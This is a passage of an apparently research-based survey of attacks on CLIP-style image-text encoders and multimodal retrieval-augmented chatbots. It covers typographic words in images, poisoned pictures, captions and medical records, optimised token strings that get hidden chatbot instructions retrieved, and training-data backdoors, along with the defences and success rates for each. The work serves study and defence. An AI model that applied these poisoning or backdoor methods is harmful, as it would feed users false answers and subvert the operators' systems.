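In a typographic attack, the attacker adds a readable word to a picture, which moves the image's embedding towards the embedding of that word. CLIP may then score a photograph of a clock beside a note with the word "taxi" on it as a better match for "a photo of a taxi" than for "a photo of a clock". Like other semantic attacks, a typographic attack works through language, but it needs no caption field because the word is in the image. It also avoids a weakness of pixel noise, which often fails on encoders other than the one used to create it.

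Placing misleading words inside images worked against nearly every well-trained encoder in the largest test so far. But that test and most others measure classification, and no published experiment seems to have measured how much a misleading word changes an image's rank in search results.

### How CLIP learned to read

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found individual neurons inside CLIP that respond to an idea in several forms. One responds to a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes another that responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. Dollar signs on a photograph of a dog could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. CLIP also mistook an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" for an iPod, an example reproduced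 in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

CLIP probably learned to recognize text in images from its training data. Web captions often repeat words shown in the picture, such as the title on a book cover, and an encoder that recognizes text can match these pairs easily. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) examined the public LAION-2B dataset and found that text inside the image mattered most among the 5% of pairs with the highest similarity scores. Models trained on such captions readily learned to match written words but got worse at representing the rest of the picture.

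### Sticky notes beside 660 objects

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 real photographs of the attack. Nine people wrote unrelated English words on sticky notes, placed each note beside an object and photographed it with their phones. The pictures cover 660 objects and 206 words. The researchers also made two edited copies of each photograph, one with the word painted over and one with a typed word in its place.

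An encoder classifies a photograph $x$ correctly if

$$\cos(f(x),\, g(\text{object})) > \cos(f(x),\, g(\text{word}))$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders. Guessing would give 50%, so an encoder below that level prefers the word on the note to the object beside it.

| Encoder | Training data | Blank note | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
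| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 97.6% | 39.7% | 20.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| SigLIP SO400M, 384-pixel input | WebLI | 99.7% | 85.4% | 84.6% |

Across 99 encoders, notes with misleading words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points when handwritten and 36 when typed. These averages include 13 weak encoders, trained on small datasets, that the notes hardly affected. Encoders that were more than 90% accurate with a blank note chose the handwritten word instead of the correct answer in about 31% of photographs, and the typed word in 43%.

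Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed words are a good substitute for handwriting in experiments. For these stronger encoders, typed and handwritten words gave the same outcome in about 85% of photographs. In nearly all the others, only the typed word misled the encoder, so tests with typed words overstate the danger from handwriting. Results for typed words are more relevant to an online shop, where a seller would normally add words with image-editing software.

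### Training data, patch size and model size

Training data made a large difference. The next table shows the accuracy of versions of ViT-B/16 on images containing handwritten words. CommonPool is a large collection of captioned web images, and DataComp is a filtered subset of it. Each model's name includes roughly how many training examples it processed.

| Training data | Examples processed | Accuracy |
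|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, captions related to ImageNet labels | 1 billion | 91.8% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 1 billion | 88.7% |
| DataComp | 1 billion | 80.1% |
| CommonPool, pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored highly | 1 billion | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | 34 billion | 69.2% |
| DataComp, larger version | 13 billion | 68.4% |

Choosing the training pairs by CLIP score lowered performance by about 18 points compared with no filtering. CLIP gives high scores to captions that repeat the text in a picture, so this filter probably keeps many of them and passes CLIP's weakness on to the new model.

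Westerhoff and colleagues attribute the differences in this table to the datasets, but the amount of training also varies. The larger DataComp version did 12 points worse than the smaller one. The weak encoders that were unaffected by the notes also fit the idea that an encoder needs a lot of training before it can recognize words in images well enough to be misled by them.

Model size showed no clear relationship with vulnerability. Patch size, the width in pixels of the squares the encoder divides a picture into, seemed to matter more. Among models trained on LAION-2B, accuracy was 74.7% with 32-pixel patches, 69.2% with 16-pixel patches and 62% to 63% for three of the four models with 14-pixel patches. The fourth, ViT-bigG/14, was the largest of those four and reached 70.9%. Smaller patches probably make letters easier to read. Larger notes also reduced accuracy more.

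The choice of word also affects how often an attack succeeds. In an experiment on sets of ImageNet pictures, choosing words by their CLIP similarity to the picture made attacks on CLIP 21% more successful than choosing them at random. A label already similar to the picture presumably needs a smaller increase in score to outrank the true one. Similarities computed with CLIP also helped against InstructBLIP, a chatbot-style model, so an attacker may not need access to the target to choose good words. SCAM's words are deliberately unrelated to the objects, so its figures may understate what a careful attacker could do, such as a seller who writes "leather" on a photo of an imitation handbag.

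SCAM tests chatbots, but none of the embedders built on multimodal language models. Three versions of LLaVA that share OpenAI's vulnerable image encoder scored 58%, 58% and 85%, with the highest score going to the version with the largest language model. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 97%. These results are mildly encouraging for embedders such as Qwen3-VL-Embedding. But the chatbots answered a direct question about what the picture showed, whereas an embedder has to summarise the whole picture, including any writing.

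### From two labels to a search ranking

SCAM's test is equivalent to image-to-text search with only two captions in the gallery. Text-to-image search works differently, because the altered picture has to compete with other pictures. Suppose that an encoder gives these scores, which are invented:

| Picture | "a photo of a clock" | "a photo of a taxi" |
|---|---|---|
| Clock with a blank note | 0.27 | 0.14 |
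| The same clock with "taxi" on the note | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| An ordinary clock | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| An ordinary taxi | 0.13 | 0.28 |

SCAM would count this as a successful attack, since the altered picture now matches "taxi" better than "clock". The picture has dropped below the ordinary clocks in a search for clocks, but it still ranks below every ordinary taxi in a search for taxis. An added word can therefore hide a picture from one search without bringing it to the top of another. Bringing a picture to the top should be easiest where the gallery has few real matches, as with a rare product name.

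A misleading word inside a picture probably raises the picture's rank in searches for that word. This is an inference from SCAM, and the size of the rise is unknown.

The closest evidence from real rankings comes from an experiment that used truthful words. In *Turning Adversaries into Allies*, Jenq and Shen (2025) wrote product titles across photos from an online marketplace, including both the query photos and the stored photos. The galleries held about 140,000 sneakers, 48,000 handbags and 401,000 trading cards, and each query had one correct match. The table shows how often the correct product ranked first in image-only searches, with and without the titles.

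| Encoder | Sneakers | Handbags | Trading cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 21.9% → 27.9% | 4.5% → 8.1% | 16.2% → 20.9% |
| SigLIP | 45.5% → 75.2% | 12.5% → 29.1% | 55.9% → 67.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | 43.0% → 66.4% | 12.5% → 23.9% | 47.5% → 59.5% |
| Perception Encoder | 52.7% → 71.8% | 8.7% → 18.2% | 46.9% → 54.8% |
| DINOv3 | 16.2% → 17.5% | 8.9% → 7.5% | 39.8% → 41.0% |

Words written in images can change rankings in large galleries, including on two encoders from 2025, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. DINOv3, which learned from images without captions, gained almost nothing from the titles, so the other encoders probably benefited by reading them, not just by matching the shapes of the letters.

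SigLIP gained far more than CLIP, although it resisted SCAM's notes better. Good resistance in a two-label test therefore doesn't mean written words have little effect on a search. Part of the difference may come from resolution, since SigLIP takes larger images, in which smaller letters stay legible.

An attacker would gain less than these sellers did, because a buyer's query photo wouldn't normally carry the same title. In Jenq and Shen's one example of a text query, adding the title to a sneaker photo raised its CLIP similarity to that title from 0.133 to 0.154. That gain is about five times the gap between "brown grass" and "blue grass" in the earlier example, so it could easily reorder close results. Writing on the photos also helps less when the system embeds the listing's title separately. SigLIP's accuracy on sneakers then rose only from 76.8% to 80.1%.

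Promotional text in images can disrupt a search even without an attacker. *Text-Guided Visual Representation Learning for Robust Multimodal E-Commerce Recommendation* (2026) describes "poster-style" listings, where an image's embedding shifts towards the advertising text and away from the product. Shoppers already see such pictures, so a misleading word in one would attract little attention. Gemini drew pictures with legible text for Shereen and colleagues, and these ranked first on GME every time. However, their content also suited the question, so the ranking can't be attributed to the text alone.

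Researchers could easily test the effect on retrieval directly by adding a false word to one picture in a gallery, recording the picture's rank in searches for that word and for its true label, and repeating this for a few thousand pictures. A harmless word of the same size would serve as a control.

### Switching off the heads that read

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the parts of CLIP that carry information about written words. CLIP's vision transformer represents each image patch as a token and adds a class token, whose final state becomes the image's embedding. At each layer, attention heads copy information between tokens. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the object and the written word from the class token. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared suddenly in the second half of the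 network.

To find the heads responsible, they put words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs. They then measured how much of each head's attention went to the patches with writing. For head $i$ in layer $\ell$, the score is

$$T_{i,\ell} = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}$$

where $A_{i,\ell,t}(x)$ is the attention that the class token pays to patch $t$ of picture $x$. A few heads had much higher scores than the rest. Dyslexify then works as follows:

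1. Rank the heads by score.
2. Switch off the highest-ranked head by setting its contribution to the class token to zero.
3. Keep it off if accuracy improves on pictures with misleading words. Otherwise, turn it back on.
4. Go on to the next head. Stop if accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall by a full point, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement.

This switched off 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and between 4% and 10% of the heads in larger models, without retraining. The next table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories. The last column shows results for a simpler defence, which detects text and blurs it before CLIP processes the picture.

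| Encoder | Ordinary pictures | Misleading words | With Dyslexify | With blurred text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Dyslexify improved accuracy on images with misleading words most for ViT-G, by 22.06 points, which was about 60% of the accuracy lost to the words. On ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures, accuracy rose slightly for ViT-B and fell by less than a point for the other four models, although ViT-L lost 1.74 points at telling aircraft apart. Blurring the text worked better on all five models and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 0.3 points. However, blurring requires running a text detector on every new image, while Dyslexify changes the encoder once.

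Hufe and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adapts to the defence. They argue that such an attack isn't feasible because a written word has no gradient to follow. But an attacker doesn't need gradients to try many words, fonts and positions and keep the best, much as MAC's caption writer does with sentences. Dyslexify might work less well against such a search.

Newer methods find the heads without labelled pictures. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, probe each head with random directions to see whether its output depends mainly on patches with writing. The same team's *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a version that suppresses head $i$ only when

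$$\frac{\varphi_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta$$

Here $\varphi_i(x)$ is the strength of the head's output for picture $x$, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation on pictures without text, and $\theta$ is the threshold. Pictures without text therefore pass through almost unchanged. For the basic method, which suppresses the heads on every picture, the paper reports improvements of up to 46.9% under attack and a loss of at most 1% on ordinary pictures.

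### The problem with document search

The loss of accuracy looks small because these tests of ordinary pictures rarely require reading. On a word-recognition test, where CLIP had to pick the written word from a short list, Dyslexify cut ViT-L's accuracy from 65.8% to 35.5%. Hufe and colleagues say their models don't suit tasks that depend on text.

Searching page screenshots requires reading the text in them. Blurring that text would erase most of a page, and suppressing attention heads only when they respond strongly to text wouldn't help, because a page full of text should make them respond strongly. Dyslexify also protects only the class token, while ColPali builds its vectors from the patches of the page.

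*StacMR* (2020) found that using the text visible in a scene improved image retrieval, and a search for a particular shop may depend on its sign. Jenq and Shen's results suggest that a marketplace would lose useful information if it ignored all text in product photos. An operator could instead embed each photo twice, with and without its text, and review listings whose rank depends heavily on the words. Manuals and reports could go through a separate encoder whose ability to recognize text is left intact.

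That wouldn't protect the documents. In SCAM, the object shows that the note is wrong, but a page of text usually has no object to contradict it. If a page falsely states that a drug is safe for children, an encoder that retrieves it for a question about that drug has encoded its meaning correctly. Another part of the system has to check whether the page is true.

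## Attacks on whole retrieval systems by poisoned content

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a retriever finds stored items that match the user's question and a language model, called the generator, writes an answer from them. Anyone who can add an item to the store can try to change what the chatbot tells its users.

In experiments, one false picture or caption was often enough to do this for a chosen question, even when the attacker knew nothing about the encoder. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a recent encoder, ranked false pictures first more often than CLIP did.

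### Two conditions for success

A planted item has to rank high enough to reach the generator, and then it has to change the answer. The chance of success is the product of two rates:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{attacker's answer} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If a poisoned item reaches the generator in 80% of attempts and changes the answer in half of those, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. The retrieval rate depends mainly on the encoder and the other items in the store. How often a retrieved item changes the answer depends on the generator, so a better encoder can't lower that rate.

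### False pictures with false captions

*MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) attacked a system that answers written questions from stored picture-caption pairs. A large version of CLIP compares the question with the pictures only. In some tests, a multimodal language model then reranks the top five pairs, with or without their captions, before the generator answers.

The first attack targets one question at a time. In one example, the question asks the colour of a singer's dress at a gala, and the right answer is black. GPT-4 chose "white" as the false answer and wrote a caption about a white dress, and the image generator Stable Diffusion drew a matching picture. This version is a black-box attack and relies entirely on the meaning of the caption and picture. A white-box version also adds noise to the picture to move its CLIP embedding closer to the question's embedding.

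They used 125 questions from the MultimodalQA benchmark and 1,261 from WebQA. Two generators had answered all of these questions wrongly without retrieval. The table shows the results with LLaVA as both reranker and generator. Each cell gives the share of planted pairs that reached the generator, followed by the share of questions that got the attacker's answer.

| Planted picture | Reranking | MultimodalQA | WebQA |
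|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | None | 36.0%, 22.4% | 58.1%, 19.4% |
| No noise | With captions | 55.2%, 40.0% | 68.3%, 20.2% |
| Optimised noise | None | 88.8%, 56.8% | 99.8%, 23.0% |
| Optimised noise | With captions | 74.4%, 48.8% | 95.9%, 22.8% |

On MultimodalQA without reranking, the noise more than doubled how often the picture was retrieved, but it had little effect on whether the picture's false content then changed the answer. The ratio of changed answers to retrievals was about 62% without noise and 64% with it.

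Reranking made the attack without noise more successful. CLIP often ranked the false picture in the top five, and the reranker then ranked it first because it matched the question so well. Reranking made the noisy pictures less successful, since the noise was fitted to CLIP and not to the reranker.

On WebQA, the attack nearly always got its pair retrieved but rarely changed the answer. Ha and colleagues point out that the generator receives two pairs there, so a genuine one can appear beside the false one. Even the 23% of answers that matched the attacker's may overstate the attack's effect. Adding noise raised retrieval from 58% to almost 100% but increased the share of matching answers by less than four percentage points. If a retrieved pair is equally persuasive with or without noise, about 14% of answers would have matched the attacker's without any planted pair. Some chance matches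 are likely because WebQA's scoring looks for key terms.

False captions alone did not make this system give the attacker's answer more often. It never retrieved captions paired with a blank or unrelated picture, because CLIP ranked only the pictures. Captions paired with the genuine picture reached the generator for 43.2% of questions, but only 4.8% of answers matched the attacker's, the same as with a blank picture. LLaVA presumably took the answer from the picture.

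The false pairs also worked on other encoders. Without noise, they lowered retrieval of the genuine pairs by up to 45.6 points on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Adding noise built on the original CLIP increased the largest drop to 56 points. Most of the transfer therefore probably came from the pictures' meaning, which is the same for every encoder.

### One item for every question

The second attack in MM-PoisonRAG is meant to spoil the answers to all questions. The attacker starts with a picture of random noise and alters it to move its embedding towards the average embedding of the questions, much like the adversarial hubs described earlier. Its retrieval therefore doesn't depend on readable content. In the caption, the attacker claims in plain language that the item is relevant, to try to influence the reranker.

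One version of the attack needed only CLIP's weights but planted five items. It cut correct answers from 59.2% to 8.8% on MultimodalQA and from 26.0% to 13.4% on WebQA. The other version planted a single item, which the researchers optimised against the retriever, reranker and generator together.

Ha and colleagues summarise the second version as reducing accuracy to 0% with one item. That is accurate for WebQA, where at most 0.6% of answers were correct. On MultimodalQA, between 1.6% and 23.2% were correct, depending on the models and the reranking. The single item also reduced accuracy much less when the reranker and the generator were different models. When LLaVA reranked the results and Qwen-VL-Chat wrote the answers, accuracy on MultimodalQA fell only from 49.6% to 47.2%, although the researchers had optimised the item against both models. They suggest that the models' different embedding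 spaces make the optimisation harder.

They also conclude that an attacker with access to only the retriever can do more damage than one with access to the whole system, but a fair comparison would give both attackers the same number of items. The retriever passes on at most five items, so five planted items can fill every place and leave the reranker no genuine item to choose. The researchers optimised both attacks on the same questions they tested them on, which probably overstates the attacks' success, as it did with the hubs.

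### Changing one detail in a relevant picture

*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker cannot control the text. The attacker takes a real picture that answers the question and edits only the detail that gives the answer. If the question is how many toes a rooster has, the attacker changes only the foot. The edited picture is still relevant to the question, so it needs no added noise to rank well.

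Language models proposed and checked the edits, and an image editor made them. The attacker had no access to the target system. The researchers added each edited picture to a collection of up to 30,000 ordinary photographs and passed only the top result to the generator. The table shows how often the edited picture came first in the largest collections.

| Retriever | Among COCO photographs | Among Flickr30K photographs |
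|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 66.8% | 70.9% |
| SigLIP | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 84.1% | 87.7% |
| Written summaries of the pictures, searched with a text embedder | 57.2–79.8% | 67.0–88.0% |

The poisoned pictures counted as relevant results, and the newest encoder retrieved more of them than the older encoders did, probably because it is better at finding relevant pictures.

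When given the edited picture, six generators, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the attacker's answer 69.8% of the time on average. The complete attack succeeded in 40% to 65% of cases. Unlike Ha and colleagues, Liang and colleagues also tested questions that the generators could answer unaided, and the picture still overrode the right answer 62.4% of the time.

Edits to colour produced the attacker's answer in 86.9% of cases, but edits to a scene's layout did so in only 53.9%. Giving the generator three pictures instead of one lowered the attack's average success rate only from 70.6% to 63.1%.

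The success rates leave out failed edits. The procedure produced a usable picture for 73% of questions on the first try, so an attacker who made one attempt per question would succeed on roughly 29% to 48% of all questions. The attacker could also retry the failed edits.

A picture of a rare bird also has few competitors among everyday photographs from COCO, whereas a real encyclopedia might contain several genuine pictures of the same species. The edits barely changed the embeddings, so a genuine picture would score about the same as the edited one, and small differences would decide which ranked first. A useful follow-up would include the original picture in the collection alongside the edited one.

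### Poisoned captions and metadata

In many collections, outsiders can edit the text more easily than the pictures. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, studied an attacker who can change only an image's caption, tags or description. Their target system scores an entry by both its picture $I$ and its text $t$:

$$\text{score}(q, I, t) = \alpha \cos(q, I) + (1-\alpha)\cos(q, t)$$

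Here $q$ is the question, each cosine compares two embeddings, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the picture. If a false caption $t'$ and the true caption $t$ belong to the same picture, the picture's contribution cancels out:

$$\text{score}(q, I, t') - \text{score}(q, I, t) = (1-\alpha)\big[\cos(q,t') - \cos(q,t)\big]$$

The false entry ranks above the true one whenever its caption is closer to the question. This explains why captions alone worked here but not in the MM-PoisonRAG system, where text had no effect on CLIP's ranking.

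A language model wrote candidate captions containing the false information. The attack selected the one closest to the question, as long as it matched the picture well enough to avoid suspicion. With CLIP as the retriever, the false entry came first for 40.4% of MultimodalQA questions and reached the top two for 89.1% of WebQA questions.

The highest reported success rate, 91.6%, needs some caution because it comes from SigLIP on MultimodalQA, where the retriever had found the right picture for only 15.2% of questions before the attack. Edemacu and Shokri also count an attack as successful whenever the generator's answer appears anywhere in the false caption. With SigLIP on WebQA, this gave a success rate of up to 25.4%, although only 11.4% of the false entries reached the generator, so at least 14 percentage points can't have come from reading the false caption.

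With CLIP and LLaVA, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 41.3% on MultimodalQA and from 38.3% to 7.9% on WebQA. Rewording the questions made little difference, as expected when the captions match the questions in meaning.

### Medical records

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes another way to combine noise and false text. The targeted system compares a patient's scan with stored scans, retrieves the closest one with its written report, and uses both to answer questions or write a new report. The attacker controls a small number of scan-report pairs and a sample of similar records, but doesn't know which patients' scans will be queries.

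Chest X-rays look alike, so a planted scan has to compete with many close matches for any query. The attack sorts the sample into 40 clusters and adds noise of up to 16/255 to one scan per cluster to move it towards the cluster's centre. GPT-5 rewrites the attached reports to be wrong but clinically plausible, because a generator with medical knowledge might reject an obvious error.

The attack lowered performance by 8.78% on average across five generators and several tasks, with planted records making up less than 1% of the store. The effect was larger for patients whose queries retrieved a planted record. With clean records, GPT-5 scored 73.2% on yes/no questions about one set of chest X-rays, on a scale where guessing scores zero. Under attack with CLIP as the retriever, it scored 63.5% overall and 50.0% on the questions that retrieved a planted record. The 50.0% is below the 61.3% it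 scored on the full set without retrieval, though the questions that retrieved a planted record may have been harder than average.

The attack needed both the noise and the false reports. Without the noise, the false reports reached the generator less often. When the noise was kept but the original reports were used, the answers largely recovered.

The next table compares the attackers. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the stores and the measures of success differ.

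| Study | What the attacker controls | Retriever | Planted item retrieved | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues, without noise or reranking | A new picture and its caption | CLIP ViT-L | 36–58% | Attacker's answer in 19–22% of cases |
| Liang and colleagues | One edited picture | CLIP, SigLIP, Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 67–88% | Attacker's answer in 46–64% |
| Edemacu and Shokri | Text attached to a picture | CLIP, OpenCLIP, FLAVA, SigLIP | 11–94% | Accuracy down 4–33 points |
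| Medical study | Noise in scans, and their reports | CLIP, BGE-VL | Depends on the number planted | Performance down 8.78% on average |

### A few tokens that win a search

An attacker may also want the system to retrieve text unrelated to the question, such as a hidden instruction to the chatbot. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that a hidden instruction alone was never retrieved in any of 11 text collections. They therefore added a short string of tokens solely to raise the text's similarity to a chosen query. This is a grey-box attack because the search for the string uses the target encoder's embeddings.

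Most of the tests used text queries, but one used 20 COCO images as queries. The researchers added their text to a gallery of 25,000 captions and used OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 as the encoder.

| Optimised tokens | Ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With only 20 images, 40% means eight successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 65%. Twenty successes out of 20 suggest a true rate above roughly 83%.

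Chang and colleagues attribute the result to the low similarity between images and their correct captions, which also helps pixel-level attacks. In their text-only tests, the attack was harder when the collection already held many documents close to the query.

The attacker needs to know the query picture or a very similar one. This is plausible if shoppers search with a manufacturer's product photo, but much less plausible if they take their own.

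### False statements and token strings are different threats

A readable false caption ranks well because it is about the right subject. Any good encoder should retrieve it, including ones the attacker has never seen, and a more accurate encoder may be more likely to do so. Detecting the attack requires finding out that the caption is false, which can be difficult if it is plausible and the picture doesn't contradict it.

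A token string has no relevant meaning and ranks well because of how a particular encoder combines tokens. An encoder that ranks it first has made an error. Such a string can fail when the encoder changes. In Chang and colleagues' tests on text embedders, a string built on a small Qwen model was retrieved for only 10% of queries on OpenAI's embedder, although strings built on OpenAI's embedder were retrieved for an average of 74% of queries across models. The tests didn't cover transfer between image-text encoders.

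Token strings and fluent lies also call for different defences. A filter for unnatural text might catch a token string but has no basis for flagging a fluent lie. In one collection, poisoned documents had an average perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is to a language model) of 154, compared with 47 for clean ones. However, a simple change to the poisoned text lowered this to 14, so a perplexity filter won't stop an attacker who knows about it.

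Checks for readable poison haven't done much better. Ha and colleagues tried a filter that removes pairs whose picture and caption don't match, but it caught none of their false pairs, because the pictures and captions did match. A combined test for odd text and altered images caught at most 10.4% of the false pairs, at a setting that also flagged 5% of genuine ones. Liang and colleagues ran a forgery detector on their edited pictures, which blocked 3.9%, and a fact-checker on automatic captions of those pictures, which blocked 22.8%. The fact-checker missed most of them because the captions usually left out the edited detail.

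Comparing an item with independent sources is more promising because it tests the claim itself. But the system must extract the claim from the picture as well as the text before a user asks about that detail.

### Poisoning the training data

Unlike the attacks discussed so far, poisoned training data changes the encoder itself. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes planting misleading image-caption pairs in public data as more realistic than controlling the training process, because developers can't thoroughly clean such large web datasets.

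Yang, He and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration of data poisoning against retrieval in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*. They fine-tuned the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP on data in which 125 pairs, or 0.08%, matched captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes. Before the attack, searches about sheep returned an aeroplane in the first five results 0.8% of the time. Afterwards they did so 86.4% of the time, even though the test captions and pictures were new to the model. Ordinary searches worked about as well as before.

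A similar attack that linked boats to dogs on COCO was weaker. A dog appeared in the top ten for 51.6% of searches about boats, up from 14.0%, but in first place for only 1.2%.

Yang and colleagues also retrained one encoder at a time and showed that an attacker can do damage through either. On COCO, poisoning only the text encoder put a dog first in 3.2% of searches, compared with 0.8% for the image encoder. Poisoning only the image encoder gave the highest-ranked dog a better average position, about 18th compared with 23rd for the text encoder.

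Two simple defences worked. A separate CLIP model could detect many of the planted pairs, because a caption about sheep doesn't match a picture of an aeroplane. Removing poorly matched pairs before training moved the best-ranked aeroplane from an average of second place to 49th. Fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data cut the share of sheep searches with an aeroplane in the top ten from 93.6% to 3.2% within 50 batches.

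These results come from fine-tuning on small datasets. Poisoning the same share of CLIP's original 400 million pairs would take 320,000 pairs, which is a lot for one attacker to publish and get into the training data. A company that fine-tunes an encoder on its own product listings is an easier target.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later made the planted captions more convincing in *ToxicTextCLIP*, an attack on CLIP during pre-training. They chose and rewrote captions so that both the main object and the background details suited the false category. They report success rates of up to 95.83% in making the model mismatch a chosen image.

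They also planted backdoors, in which a particular word or sentence in the query brings up pictures from a category the attacker chose. The most effective backdoor ranked such a picture first for 98.68% of queries containing the trigger. Backdoors don't affect other searches, so ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal them. Yao and colleagues note that text also suits this purpose because websites compress and crop pictures but usually leave captions intact.

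*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review, describes the defence CleanCLIP as effective against a variety of backdoors, but Yao and colleagues report that their attack gets past CleanCLIP and two other defences, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP. These findings can both be right, since a defence may stop the attacks it was designed for and miss a newer one. Yang and colleagues' filter wasn't among the three defences, and it might still catch some of the newer attack's captions, because they also don't match their pictures.

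### From test systems to real ones

All these results come from test systems that researchers built, sometimes using commercial models. None of the experiments attacked a live search engine or online shop. The seller who plants a false product photo to mislead a shopping assistant is a hypothetical example from Ha and colleagues.

The closest real case that Chang and colleagues cite is EchoLeak, a vulnerability recorded in 2025 that let a malicious email make an AI system leak private data without the user doing anything. EchoLeak shows that planted content can be dangerous in a real product, but it involved only text, so it doesn't show how often a false picture or caption would get through an image-text search.

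## Theories of why small changes mislead encoders

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why small changes to a text or a picture mislead encoders such as CLIP, but none fully explains both semantic and pixel-level attacks. The best supported is that contrastive training rarely rewards an encoder for getting word order and relations right. This explains some semantic attacks but not the effect of pixel noise.

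| Explanation | What it predicts about semantic attacks | What it predicts about pixel-level attacks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a bag of words is enough to succeed in training | Captions with rearranged words score about as well as true ones | Nothing | Experiments that changed the training |
| Image and text embeddings lie in separate regions | Small changes to stored captions can reorder results | An image that noise moves towards the texts ranks high in many searches | A theorem, tested with random noise but not with attacks |
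| One cosine space can't represent everything | Swapped attributes, changed positions and negations mislead every such encoder | Nothing | Fits benchmark scores, but other experiments contradict part of it |
| Resisting one kind of error worsens the other | Training to ignore rewording can hide false edits, and the reverse | Training to ignore strong noise can hide real changes | Tested on handwritten digits |

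### Why the loss rarely punishes ignored word order

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) hypothesize that contrastive training only requires a model to pick out which caption in the batch belongs to an image, and that the model can usually do this from the caption's words without using their order.

Take a photograph of a dog chasing a child, in a batch with three other pairs that show a bus, two zebras and a plate of pasta. Suppose that the true caption scores 0.30 and the other three score 0.10. With the multiplier at CLIP's limit of 100, the image's share of the loss is

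$$-\log\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+3e^{10}} \approx 0.000000006$$

An encoder that ignores word order gets this near-perfect result too. It is penalised only if the batch also contains "a child chasing a dog":

| Wrong captions in the batch | Loss if the encoder ignores word order | Loss if it scores the reversed caption 0.05 lower |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated captions | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same three and the reversed caption | 0.693 | 0.007 |

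Random batches seldom contain a caption with the same words in a different order. If one in a thousand did, ignoring word order would add only 0.0007 on average to this image's loss. Filling the batch with 32,767 unrelated captions wouldn't help, because at a score of 0.10 each they would raise the loss to only about 0.00007.

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *A Fistful of Words*, removed almost all grammar from 90% of about three million training captions by shuffling the words, deleting the thousand most common ones and keeping at most four words in each. A model trained on the full set classified 30.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 29.5% for one trained on intact captions. However, the other 10% of captions were intact, both encoders had been trained beforehand, and naming the main object in a picture doesn't require word order.

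Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested retrieval after shuffling the words of every caption in COCO. The share of images for which CLIP ranked a correct caption first fell from 50.3% to 34.1%. CLIP therefore lost about a third of its correct answers, though the paper calls the losses in these tests marginal. A true bag-of-words encoder, which ignores word order, would have lost none. When only the nouns and adjectives changed places, which makes many captions false, CLIP still scored 42.0%. An encoder can therefore do fairly well on a standard retrieval test without using much of the sentence structure.

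On ARO's relation test, CLIP averaged 59% across relations. Ordinary fine-tuning on COCO raised this to 64%, and fine-tuning with hard negatives, which produced NegCLIP, raised it to 80%. This supports the hypothesis, but less strongly than the averages suggest. NegCLIP scored 100% on "eating" and 99% on "wearing", where the wrong caption is often absurd. It scored only 50%, no better than guessing, on "to the left of" and "to the right of", where both captions are plausible and which make up about 65% of the test cases. NegCLIP may therefore have learned mainly to reject odd sentences.

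### The encoders know more than their comparison shows

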